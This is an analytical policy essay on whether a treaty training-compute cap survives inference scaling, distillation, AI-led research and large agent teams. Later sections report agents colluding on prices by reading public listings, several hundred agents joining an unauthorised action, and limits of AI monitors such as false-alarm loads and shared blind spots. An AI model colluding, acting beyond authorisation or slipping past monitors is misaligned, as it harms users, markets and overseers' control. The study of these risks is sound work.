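In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. A model could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs it was told whether each answer was correct. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the model summarized it and continued from the summary.

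| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

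Scores on the medical benchmark barely changed after a 600-fold increase in tokens. The small gain on TerminalBench is less informative, because its usual token budget was already large and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points when they weren't. The scoring also makes the leak argument look stronger, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. Success rates fell on most benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission. A user who can't recognise the right answer would benefit less from the extra tokens than the gains in the table imply.

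In computer security, a model can easily check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed 71 exercises in which a model must exploit a flaw in a system to find hidden text. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the full token budget cost about $10 on average.

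AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the effect of more run-time computing by the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

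Some of that increase isn't a substitute for training. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that inference costs can rise because a model spends more relative to what a person would cost for the same task, or because it takes on longer tasks. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's. An agent stopped at 2.5 million tokens may not have had enough to finish. A model with ten times the training might have needed a similar number, so the increase from 40 minutes to 4 hours doesn't show how much training the extra inference compute can replace. It does mean that a test with a low token limit can greatly underestimate what a grandfathered model can do.

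Run-time computing on this scale is tiny compared with training. A model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens, which is one hundred-thousandth of MIRI's cap. The longest run that AISI mentions used up to a billion tokens, or about 2×10^20 FLOP for a model of that size. It was part of MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which a model has to rebuild existing software from scratch, and the work would have taken a human engineer weeks.

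### Whether the gains run out

The main reply to Ord is that more inference eventually stops helping. Epoch AI says training and inference can usually be traded for each other only over a few orders of magnitude. In a response to Ord's work on inference costs, Epoch AI agreed that scaling inference often seems more efficient, but only for tasks that a model can solve at all. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among the models released in every half-year studied, and the runs that used the most tokens usually did not have the highest scores. If training sets a ceiling on what each model can do, a training cap still works, although the ceiling is higher than a short test would suggest.

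Ruiloba Portilla's curves are not strong evidence for such a ceiling. They join the best scores of different models rather than following one model as its budget grows. Test scores also have to level off as they approach 100 per cent. And the analysis leaves out repeated attempts with a checker, the method that has kept working over the widest range.

Open-ended tasks avoid the problem of a maximum score. In a July 2026 experiment, METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it measured their final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

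METR also compared the agents with people, who needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents did better on small budgets, but people did better once the budget passed a threshold, which ranged from zero to $3,000 depending on the model. METR thought its set-up wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, but it doubted that a better set-up would have raised the largest speed-up the agents reached. So for at least some AI research work, spending more on the older models produced no progress, and spending more on the newer ones helped only up to a point.

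Ord counters that developers keep pushing the plateaus back. The February essay cites ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which scores had not levelled off even when OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But that comparison mixes several models. The smallest reasoning models scored between 8 and 13 per cent and o3 scored between 76 and 88, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more inference from that of a better model. Only the 12-point difference between o3's own settings comes from similar systems.

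Later evidence supports Ord better. AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed, while older models gained less. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. The newer models improved mainly by solving harder problems and solving them more reliably, while their efficiency improved less consistently.

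All of this evidence compares newer models with older ones. A treaty that froze the older models' weights would probably stop most of that growth for them, but not all of it. Engineers could still write better software for managing an agent's memory and checking its work, and the draft's allowance for post-training might let them teach a model to use longer runs. AISI could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from such software rather than the models, though its comparison suggested that the models mattered.

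The date of the freeze therefore matters a great deal. The newest models have the most room to improve with more inference compute, and nobody has found where many of their performance curves level off.

### New models catching up and old models improving

Inference could weaken a cap in two ways, and a quota on grandfathered models deals with only one of them.

A new model trained below the cap might catch up with an older one trained above it. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a new model trained at MIRI's cap would take five to six years to match the present performance of Grok 4, which used 500 times as much training compute. If extra inference substituted for 100 times more training compute, algorithmic progress would close the remaining fivefold gap in about a year and a half. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent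 that progress, but they don't stop anyone from using more inference.

A quota on old models cannot stop new models from catching up, and could speed this up by giving companies a reason to replace their rationed models with unrationed ones. But a new model that catches up does not raise the highest level of ability in the world until it overtakes the best old model. Larger models also perform better when both use the same number of tokens, so the old models would keep their lead if their operators could use as many tokens. The danger is greater if the new models have weaker safeguards or if their developers release the weights.

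To close this gap, a treaty would have to lower the training cap, limit inference for all models, or count inference toward the cap. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting it. A regulator would convert any inference above the normal amount into the training it replaces, then add that to the model's total. They admit that this would be hard to enforce in mathematics and coding, where inference can replace so much training that regulators would have to watch hundreds of small models. The conversion is also easy to get wrong. In their own example, they count an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as three orders of magnitude instead of four.

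In the February essay, Ord objects to including inference in a threshold because existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and this one would depend on how someone used the object. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. This would be easier to check, but most leading models now reason at length, so it would come close to lowering the threshold for everyone.

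The other possibility is that a grandfathered model will become more capable than it was on the day of the freeze, with no change to its weights. This would raise the highest level of ability in the world if the model was already the best. A quota on old models could limit this gain, but it would have to restrict the computing used for each task. The earlier example of a limit on total computing, 10^25 FLOP a month, would allow a model with 100 billion active parameters to make a million attempts of 50 million tokens each. The operator could instead make 10,000 attempts with a hundred times as many tokens each. A limit on the total would restrict how many difficult problems the operator could work on, but not how much computing it could use on any one of them.

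Aguirre's limit on the computing behind one output is the right kind of limit, but 10^27 FLOP is far too high for this purpose. It would let a model trained with 10^26 FLOP use more than four million times the compute of a billion-token run. A limit low enough to prevent large gains from inference would need to be closer to 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per task. Such a limit would also stop agents from doing ordinary software projects that take a person weeks, since a regulator can't tell from the token count whether a model is working on a dangerous problem or just a long one.

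The limit could be tied to testing. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they will allow per call to a model, and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. A treaty could forbid operators to run grandfathered models above the budget at which inspectors tested them. The declared budget would have to cover whole tasks, because, as Caparelli Piochi notes, a single agent task can involve hundreds of calls. Inspectors could raise the limit after further tests.

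This would work only where a company controls the computers that run the model. If the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored can run 320 instances, as estimated earlier, they could process 50 million tokens in about 52 minutes and a billion in about 17 hours. Anyone with that hardware and an open-weight model could therefore exceed the tested budget without an inspector knowing.

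## Using a retained model to build a better one

A limit on compute per task would restrict what a retained model can do in a single task, but developers can reuse the results. They can train a new model on text the retained model generated, or adopt a training method it discovered. This can make a new model below the cap more capable than its own training compute would suggest, even if the retained model's weights don't change.

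### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a large "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce them. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar ways of reusing a model can cut the training compute needed for a given ability by up to a factor of ten.

Their evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less training compute, a saving of 2.5 times. Much of the case for ten times relies on students being smaller than their teachers. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than the language model it learned from. But a smaller model doesn't necessarily take proportionally less compute to train. A stronger result comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. New agents that began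 by learning from trained ones needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, then surpassed its final performance by 42 per cent.

If distillation cut training compute tenfold, a student trained at MIRI's cap would perform like an ordinary model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4's training used 50 times as much. Distillation from the best old models would therefore mostly spread abilities that already exist. That could still be dangerous, because the student takes little compute to run, its developer may release the weights, and a quota on models above the cap wouldn't cover it.

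Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher, a model that a developer trains above a legal threshold, never releases, and uses to produce student models below the threshold. A treaty would forbid anyone to train a new such teacher, but laboratories could still use unreleased models they already had. A register of grandfathered models would therefore have to include unreleased models as well as those on sale.

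### Iterated distillation and amplification

Iterated distillation and amplification uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, trains a new version to give answers of that quality without the extra inference, and repeats. Ord illustrates the method with AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind began with a network that chose Go moves at random. Two copies played each other 25,000 times, while a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead. The search chose better moves than the network could alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict those moves and the winner of each game.

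The improved network then guided a stronger search, which produced better games for the next round of training. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to none. Its improvement levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 cycles by Ord's calculation.

A language model could use long reasoning in place of search to produce better answers, then be trained on them. If this worked, it would weaken a training cap more than ordinary inference scaling does, because the trained model would keep some of the gain and the next cycle would start from there. With ordinary inference scaling, a user who applies a hundred times more compute to one answer has to do so again for the next.

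Ord doubts that the method would work as well for language models as it did in Go. Progress might level off after a few cycles, or each cycle might need a larger model or years of engineering. Like making repeated attempts at a problem, the method depends on telling good answers from bad ones, and a model trained on its own unchecked essays could learn to repeat its mistakes. In October 2025, Ord noted that no laboratory was known to have used the full method successfully on language models. OpenAI had reportedly used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3, which would amount to one cycle.

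Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that developers were preparing for such a loop. Relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute, models have shrunk by about 42 per cent a year. Smaller models and falling prices make it cheaper to generate long reasoning for training. But a company that only wanted to serve customers cheaply would make the same choices. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that it's impossible to tell from the data whether anyone is running the loop.

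### How the rules count generated data

Suppose a retained model has 100 billion active parameters and took 10^26 FLOP to train. A developer uses it to generate 1 trillion tokens of reasoning, which takes 2×10^23 FLOP. The developer then adds 4 trillion tokens of human text and trains a new model with 30 billion active parameters on the mixture. This training run takes 9×10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's cap.

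The MIRI draft counts only the 9×10^23 FLOP, because writing the reasoning did not change any model's parameters. Aguirre's accounting adds the compute for writing the reasoning and for training the teacher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fall between these two. To measure a model against the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, developers must count the compute used to generate training data that they keep private, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

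The table applies each method to the example and compares the result with MIRI's cap. It also includes a proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos to lower the threshold tenfold for models built by reusing others.

| Rule | FLOP recorded | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 9×10^23 | 10 per cent below |
| European Commission | 1.1×10^24 | 10 per cent above |
| Aguirre | about 1.01×10^26 | about 100 times the limit |
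| Pistillo and Villalobos, limit lowered to 10^23 | 9×10^23 | 9 times the limit |

The Commission's method works best against heavy filtering. If the teacher generated ten times as much text and the developer kept the best tenth, the Commission would count all of it and the total would rise to 2.9×10^24 FLOP, while the MIRI figure would not change.

The Commission exempts generated data that is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. In the example, the developer could get back under the cap by publishing the reasoning, which would also give it to everyone else. The method is also too imprecise for a model this close to the cap, because the Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent and the generated data adds only 22 per cent to the student's own training.

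Counting the compute used to generate training data does little to stop distillation itself, because the generated reasoning gets most of its value from the 10^26 FLOP spent training the teacher. Aguirre's rule counts the teacher's training compute, but it was written for a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Combined with MIRI's cap, it would prohibit any student of a model above the cap, however few tokens the student learned from. Recent web text includes pages written by such models, so the combination could ban almost all new language models unless people had substantially changed those pages. Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest regulating a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold. That could have the same result unless drafters defined distillation narrowly or set a minimum share of generated data.

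### Reinforcement learning and the post-training limit

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it. The MIRI draft does not specify whether the compute used to generate the attempts counts towards its 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training.

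The draft lists reinforcement learning and iterative self-play as examples of training runs. The most natural reading counts the model's attempts as part of the run, because the process can't work without them. But a developer could generate the attempts beforehand as ordinary inference, save the best and train on those. Only the training step would clearly be a training run, although the resulting model might be much the same.

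For an old model with 100 billion active parameters, the limit would allow the following amounts of learning.

| What counts | Tokens the model could learn from |
|---|---|
| Learning only | 167 billion |
| Writing and learning, with every attempt used | 125 billion |
| Writing and learning, with one attempt in 16 used | 26 billion |

The ambiguity makes little difference if the developer uses every attempt, but it makes a sixfold difference if the developer keeps one in 16. It would matter far more for a system like AlphaGo Zero, which calls the network thousands of times in its search.

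Counting the attempts better fits the limit's purpose. Scher and colleagues wanted to prevent large changes to models that people could still use, and choosing the best of 16 attempts can make each training token more effective. The treaty could settle the question by adopting the Commission's rule that discarded samples count.

Even then, 10^23 FLOP might allow substantial changes to the largest models. Pistillo and Villalobos propose ignoring fine-tuning until it reaches 15 per cent of the original training compute, because they calculate that a statistically clear improvement in general ability takes about that much. For the teacher in the example, trained with 10^26 FLOP, that would be 1.5×10^25 FLOP, or 150 times MIRI's limit. But they also cite evidence that one method greatly improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute, and 0.1 per cent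 of the teacher's would be within MIRI's limit.

### Research by the retained model

A retained model could also help people find more efficient ways to train. If a new method halved the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a developer could reach with 10^24 FLOP, the cap in this example, a level that used to take 2×10^24. This could happen even if the new model were not trained on any text the old one wrote.

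The MIRI draft's training count would not include the inference used to make the discovery. The Commission excludes computing that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", but does not say whether the exclusion applies if an AI agent learns the lesson and rewrites the training program itself. Aguirre's definition could include the agent's work, since a different finding might have produced a different model. Tracing every past experiment that influenced a training program would be nearly impossible.

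AI already does a substantial share of this research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude models rated how much of the work AI had led, and people supervised that work. The estimate therefore depends on what the company's own models counted as leading. Claude's share of the work is also weak evidence of how much faster research is going. If Claude led many projects that nobody would otherwise have started, its share could rise without the important projects finishing sooner.

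Estimates of speed are also uncertain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that in November METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. These findings are compatible because a comparison with the previous year can also reflect changes in staff, chips and methods. Outsiders can't properly check METR's result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and says that much of the redacted evidence had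 several plausible interpretations.

When individual employees work faster, the whole company speeds up by less, partly because researchers still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research takes that to mean a gain of about 40 times and guesses that about five times would be enough. Because these two figures differ eightfold, surveys of employees' productivity can't show how quickly a cap would lose its effect.

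### A direct test of research ability

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Its eight AI research tasks included selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested planned the experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them. This agent was the same in every run, so programming skill had little effect on the comparison. Each run was limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and 120 hours overall.

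Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and the models were compared with the best human attempt. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

This measure of efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching good results, and the three-month trend overstates how fast the results are improving.

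Progress on the tasks was also easier to measure than in much real research. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and models could see how well they were doing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older Claude models on four tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had the scoring method, so the result doesn't show how well people would have done without it.

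Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, which weakens this as evidence of a gap between models and people. *TasteVal* does not test the choice of research problems, where original ideas might matter more.

Under a treaty, the three-month trend would probably slow sharply, because it comes from successive new models, but an old model could still improve by thinking more. Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning while its experiments ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment ended. It then appeared to use the computing power for its experiments 1.38 times as efficiently, although the confidence interval did not rule out zero improvement. Total cost rose by 53 per cent.

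The experiments would be easy to hide. Forty hours on an H100 at full speed is about 1.4×10^20 FLOP, roughly one-seventieth of the amount at which MIRI's draft requires approval, and one chip is far below the draft's monitoring threshold. *TasteVal* does not show how often methods found at this scale would work in training runs thousands of times larger.

### What a quota could prevent

A deployment quota would slow these activities only if it restricted the developer's internal use. By the earlier estimate of 20 instances per chip, 100,000 H100s could generate the 10^12 tokens in the distillation example in less than three hours. This would use only 2 per cent of the example monthly quota of 10^25 FLOP. A company with less capacity than it wanted could turn away customers and keep using the model to develop its successor.

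A quota that counted only customers' use would make this worse by freeing up chips for internal work, which would remain unlimited. It would also push the most important use out of public view. Ord warns that when developers use inference to train better models internally, outsiders may not know how capable those models are. The EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a developer puts a model on the European market.

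Even a limit on internal use would have to be very low to restrict research. The low end of AISI's estimate is a billion tokens for each week of a person's work. At that rate, agents doing the work of 100 people would need about 4×10^11 tokens a month. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use 8×10^22 FLOP to process them, which is less than 1 per cent of the example quota.

A treaty could instead forbid developers to train new models on text written by models above the cap, or to use those models for AI research. This would address the problem directly and leave ordinary customers alone, but inspectors would find it harder to check than a total. The MIRI draft would let them examine the training data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so they could look for large collections of generated reasoning, but a developer could disguise the text by having a small model rewrite it. Smaller runs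 would escape this check. Scher and colleagues considered models trained with about 10^22 FLOP harmless under the methods of 2025, but warned that research progress could change that. Better distillation is one kind of progress that could make such models dangerous.

The MIRI draft also addresses automated research more directly, by restricting work that would improve the methods used to create frontier models, including reinforcement learning and data generation, whether a person or an AI does it. If governments could enforce that, they would not need a deployment quota to stop retained models from discovering better training methods. However, the restriction covers only improvements, so a developer could still distil a model using a known method. It also leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. People could therefore keep finding better ways to make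 a model reason at length, which is the amplification half of iterated distillation and amplification.

The research ban would be harder to enforce with AI agents than with people. Inspectors could interview the many employees of a large human project, and any of them might report a violation, whereas a few people could run hundreds of agents on unmonitored chips. But a discovery weakens the cap most when someone uses it in a large training run, and inspectors would already have the code for any such run. If they knew which training methods were permitted, they could check that code for new ones, even if they had missed the research behind them.

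## What the number of running copies adds to risk

A few people running hundreds of agents could do AI research that inspectors would miss. Whether that justifies limiting the number of agents depends on how danger grows with scale when the model stays the same. Twice as many cars cause roughly twice as many accidents, but governments don't usually ration cars to prevent accidents. A limit on scale needs a stronger justification, such as harm that grows faster than use or appears only above a certain level of use.

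There are four arguments for thinking that running more copies of a model adds risk. Many copies working together may be able to do things that one copy cannot. Identical copies may all fail at the same moment. The number of people supervising AI doesn't grow with the number of copies. And once much of the economy relies on a model, governments will find it hard to withdraw the model, even if it proves dangerous.

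### Large agent teams in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found it had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

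If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second and sent about three messages an hour, so they worked mostly alone. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. If it had 100 billion active parameters, generating the tokens would have taken 2.6×10^22 FLOP, less than 3 per cent of MIRI's training cap, and 500 H100s could have run all the agents, by the earlier estimate of 20 instances per chip. A model ten times larger would need ten times as much compute and ten times as many chips. Neither estimate includes processing the text that the agents read.

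Anthropic used dozens of agents and one researcher to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with about 6 billion tokens. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt with 1,000 agents, one of which assigned work to the other 999. They finished in 28.7 hours without human steering and used a third as many tokens.

Anthropic also had about 950 agents search DNA databases for 21 hours. They found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre thought people had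 probably guided the search more than that. He also called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Bassi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that nobody at the company knows what the system does.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a much smaller team of 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and found 266 flaws.

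| Task | Agents | Time | Tokens written | FLOP, if 100 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI) | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | 2.6×10^22 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second attempt (Martin) | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion | 4×10^20 |
| DNA search (Anthropic) | about 950 | 21 hours | – | – |
| Euler equations (OpenAI) | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | – | – |
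| Software flaws (Anthropic) | 45 | – | 27 million | 5×10^18 |

These results show that developers can put thousands of agents to productive use, but not how much the number of agents contributed, because nobody reported a smaller team of the same model trying the same problem. OpenAI's agents used the solution to a related problem, on the Euler equations, which a team a hundredth the size had found. OpenAI also switched its agents to a better-trained version of the model during the work. Anthropic's second Fermat team used a newer model than the first and started with 47 results the first had proved.

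### Whether many copies can do what one cannot

A team of agents can do more than its members could alone only if the problem can be split into parts or many attempts make success more likely. The agents also need to share what they learn and recognize which partial results are good.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 unfamiliar puzzle games, both in teams that shared notes and results and in equal numbers working separately. Teams of five solved 8 per cent of the games on average, while the best of five separate agents solved 2.2 per cent. It took 13 separate agents to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five, so the advantage of working in a team grew with team size.

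The model failed all 64 solo trials of one game, but teams of five solved it 65 per cent of the time. Extra attempts alone can't explain this. The highest solo success rate reasonably consistent with 64 failures is about 4.6 per cent, and at that rate at least one of five separate attempts would succeed only 21 per cent of the time.

Working as a team did not always help. All of the five-agent teams' successes came from four games, and on seven games the teams made slightly less progress than separate agents. Separate agents also did better when each agent could write no more than about 400,000 tokens, because teams used some of their limited tokens to coordinate. On a set of command-line tasks with less reliable feedback on partial solutions, two agents working together did no better than two working separately.

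Anthropic's search for software flaws shows how a comparison can exaggerate the value of having agents work as a team. Agents working separately found only 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, but they were told to search only the core code. About half of the 266 flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, both methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

Other studies found that adding agents helped little or made results worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), results first improved and then worsened as the team grew, while token use rose with the square of the team's size. One older model's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by about 27 per cent when the team grew from one agent to eight. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that the gain from each additional identical agent soon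 approached zero. These experiments mostly used questions with short answers, which leave little work to divide.

Results for current models on longer tasks are also mixed. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on building software, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant. When Anthropic had teams build a computer game, the share of contributions that agents merged into the shared program fell as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, steeply for two older models. Some newer models avoided conflicts mainly by working in separate files.

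Some work also has to happen in order, however many agents are available. Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) gives the example of engineers improving a robot factory, who must build and test one change before they can design the next. If 5 per cent of a project has to happen in sequence, 100 agents can finish it about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast. Trammell expects better tools for dividing and coordinating work to raise these limits, and notes that AI agents are easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and records without years of education.

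Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes that adding agents mainly speeds up work and helps much less with harder problems. One of Naam's examples is OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence about agents, because the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them. The game that only teams could solve is evidence against Naam's conclusion, though it involved five agents rather than a million.

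Diminishing returns weaken the argument for a quota. A very large team is less dangerous than its size suggests, and cutting it from 10,000 agents to 1,000 may remove little of its ability. The Euler result took fewer than 100 agents, so a quota meant to stop teams from doing what single agents can't might have to limit them to dozens of agents or fewer.

The number of copies an operator can run also depends on how much compute each one needs. Ord argues that if the first human-level models need a great deal of inference compute, they will have less impact at first, because the world's chips can run fewer of them. More efficient inference would remove that limit without any change to the weights.

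### Identical copies fail alike

Copies of a model have the same weights, so a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. This weakens the usual protection against a mistake, which is that other people won't make the same one.

Suppose 10,000 copies run every day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each day. The average is 10 failures a day whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, a day with more than 30 is extremely unlikely. If all the copies respond identically to a shared trigger, nothing goes wrong on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day all 10,000 fail. Emergency services, insurers and backup systems that can handle 10 failures may be unable to handle 10,000 at once.

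Real copies fall between these extremes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) estimates where, using a formula from survey statistics. If N agents give answers with correlation ρ, they provide as much evidence as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. On hard multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.85 after agents had seen one another's answers, so 30 agents provided as much evidence as about 1.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a million agents would also be equivalent to about 1.2. Of the changes tested, only mixing models from three developers got past this limit. The main experiments used small models, so the exact numbers may not apply to the best ones.

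Anthropic has seen the same tendency in its own recent models. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity all decided to keep asking for their jobs to run, up to 30 times a second. In one trial they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly because they will have different instructions and histories, but still more uniformly than people.

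Copies can also act together without exchanging messages. Anthropic had between three and eight agents set prices in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could talk privately. After Anthropic removed every private channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Under a limit on the speed of one connected system, those agents would probably count as separate businesses.

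The case for limiting the number of copies is stronger here than for teamwork, because fewer copies mean fewer simultaneous failures. But the limit would have to cover all the copies in the world, since a thousand companies with 100 instances each could fail together just as one company with 100,000 could. A quota also wouldn't make failures less correlated. Governments could do that without reducing total use by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to use models from different developers. A training cap makes this harder if it leaves only a few very capable models, since most users will want the same ones.

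### Human oversight does not grow with the copies

A developer can double the number of running instances in minutes but cannot double its trained reviewers as quickly. Anthropic notes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. At about 5 tokens a second, a person would need about 3,600 working years to read everything the Navier–Stokes team wrote. Spending one minute on each of the team's messages would take more than 22 working years.

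Large groups of agents can act beyond what people have authorised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that several hundred agents in one evaluation joined an unauthorised action.

AI can do the monitoring, and an operator can add AI monitors as fast as it adds agents. Martin explains that each agent in the second Fermat run worked in an isolated environment with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor later reviewed every action. A computer also checked the finished proof, so nobody had to trust the agents' reasoning.

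People have to check the alarms a monitor raises. If 10,000 agents each take one action a minute and the monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000, it raises 600 false alarms an hour. At five minutes each, checking them would keep 50 people continuously busy. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. If the monitor is another copy of the same model, it may also share the blind spot that caused the problem. Central checking still seems to help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 arrangements of agents and found that errors spread more in teams without it.

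The argument therefore supports limiting the number of agents per unit of oversight. A fixed quota would treat an operator with good monitors and isolated agents the same as one with neither. A licence that lets an operator run more agents as it shows it can handle the alarms would be a better fit, and would give the operator a reason to improve its monitoring.

### Dependence makes a model hard to withdraw

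A treaty may allow older models to stay in service on the assumption that governments can withdraw one if it proves dangerous. Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as more people use it, because businesses build software around it and workers lose practice at the tasks they have handed over. A government that finds a flaw may then delay acting, or demand much stronger evidence than it would have wanted before the model was widely used.

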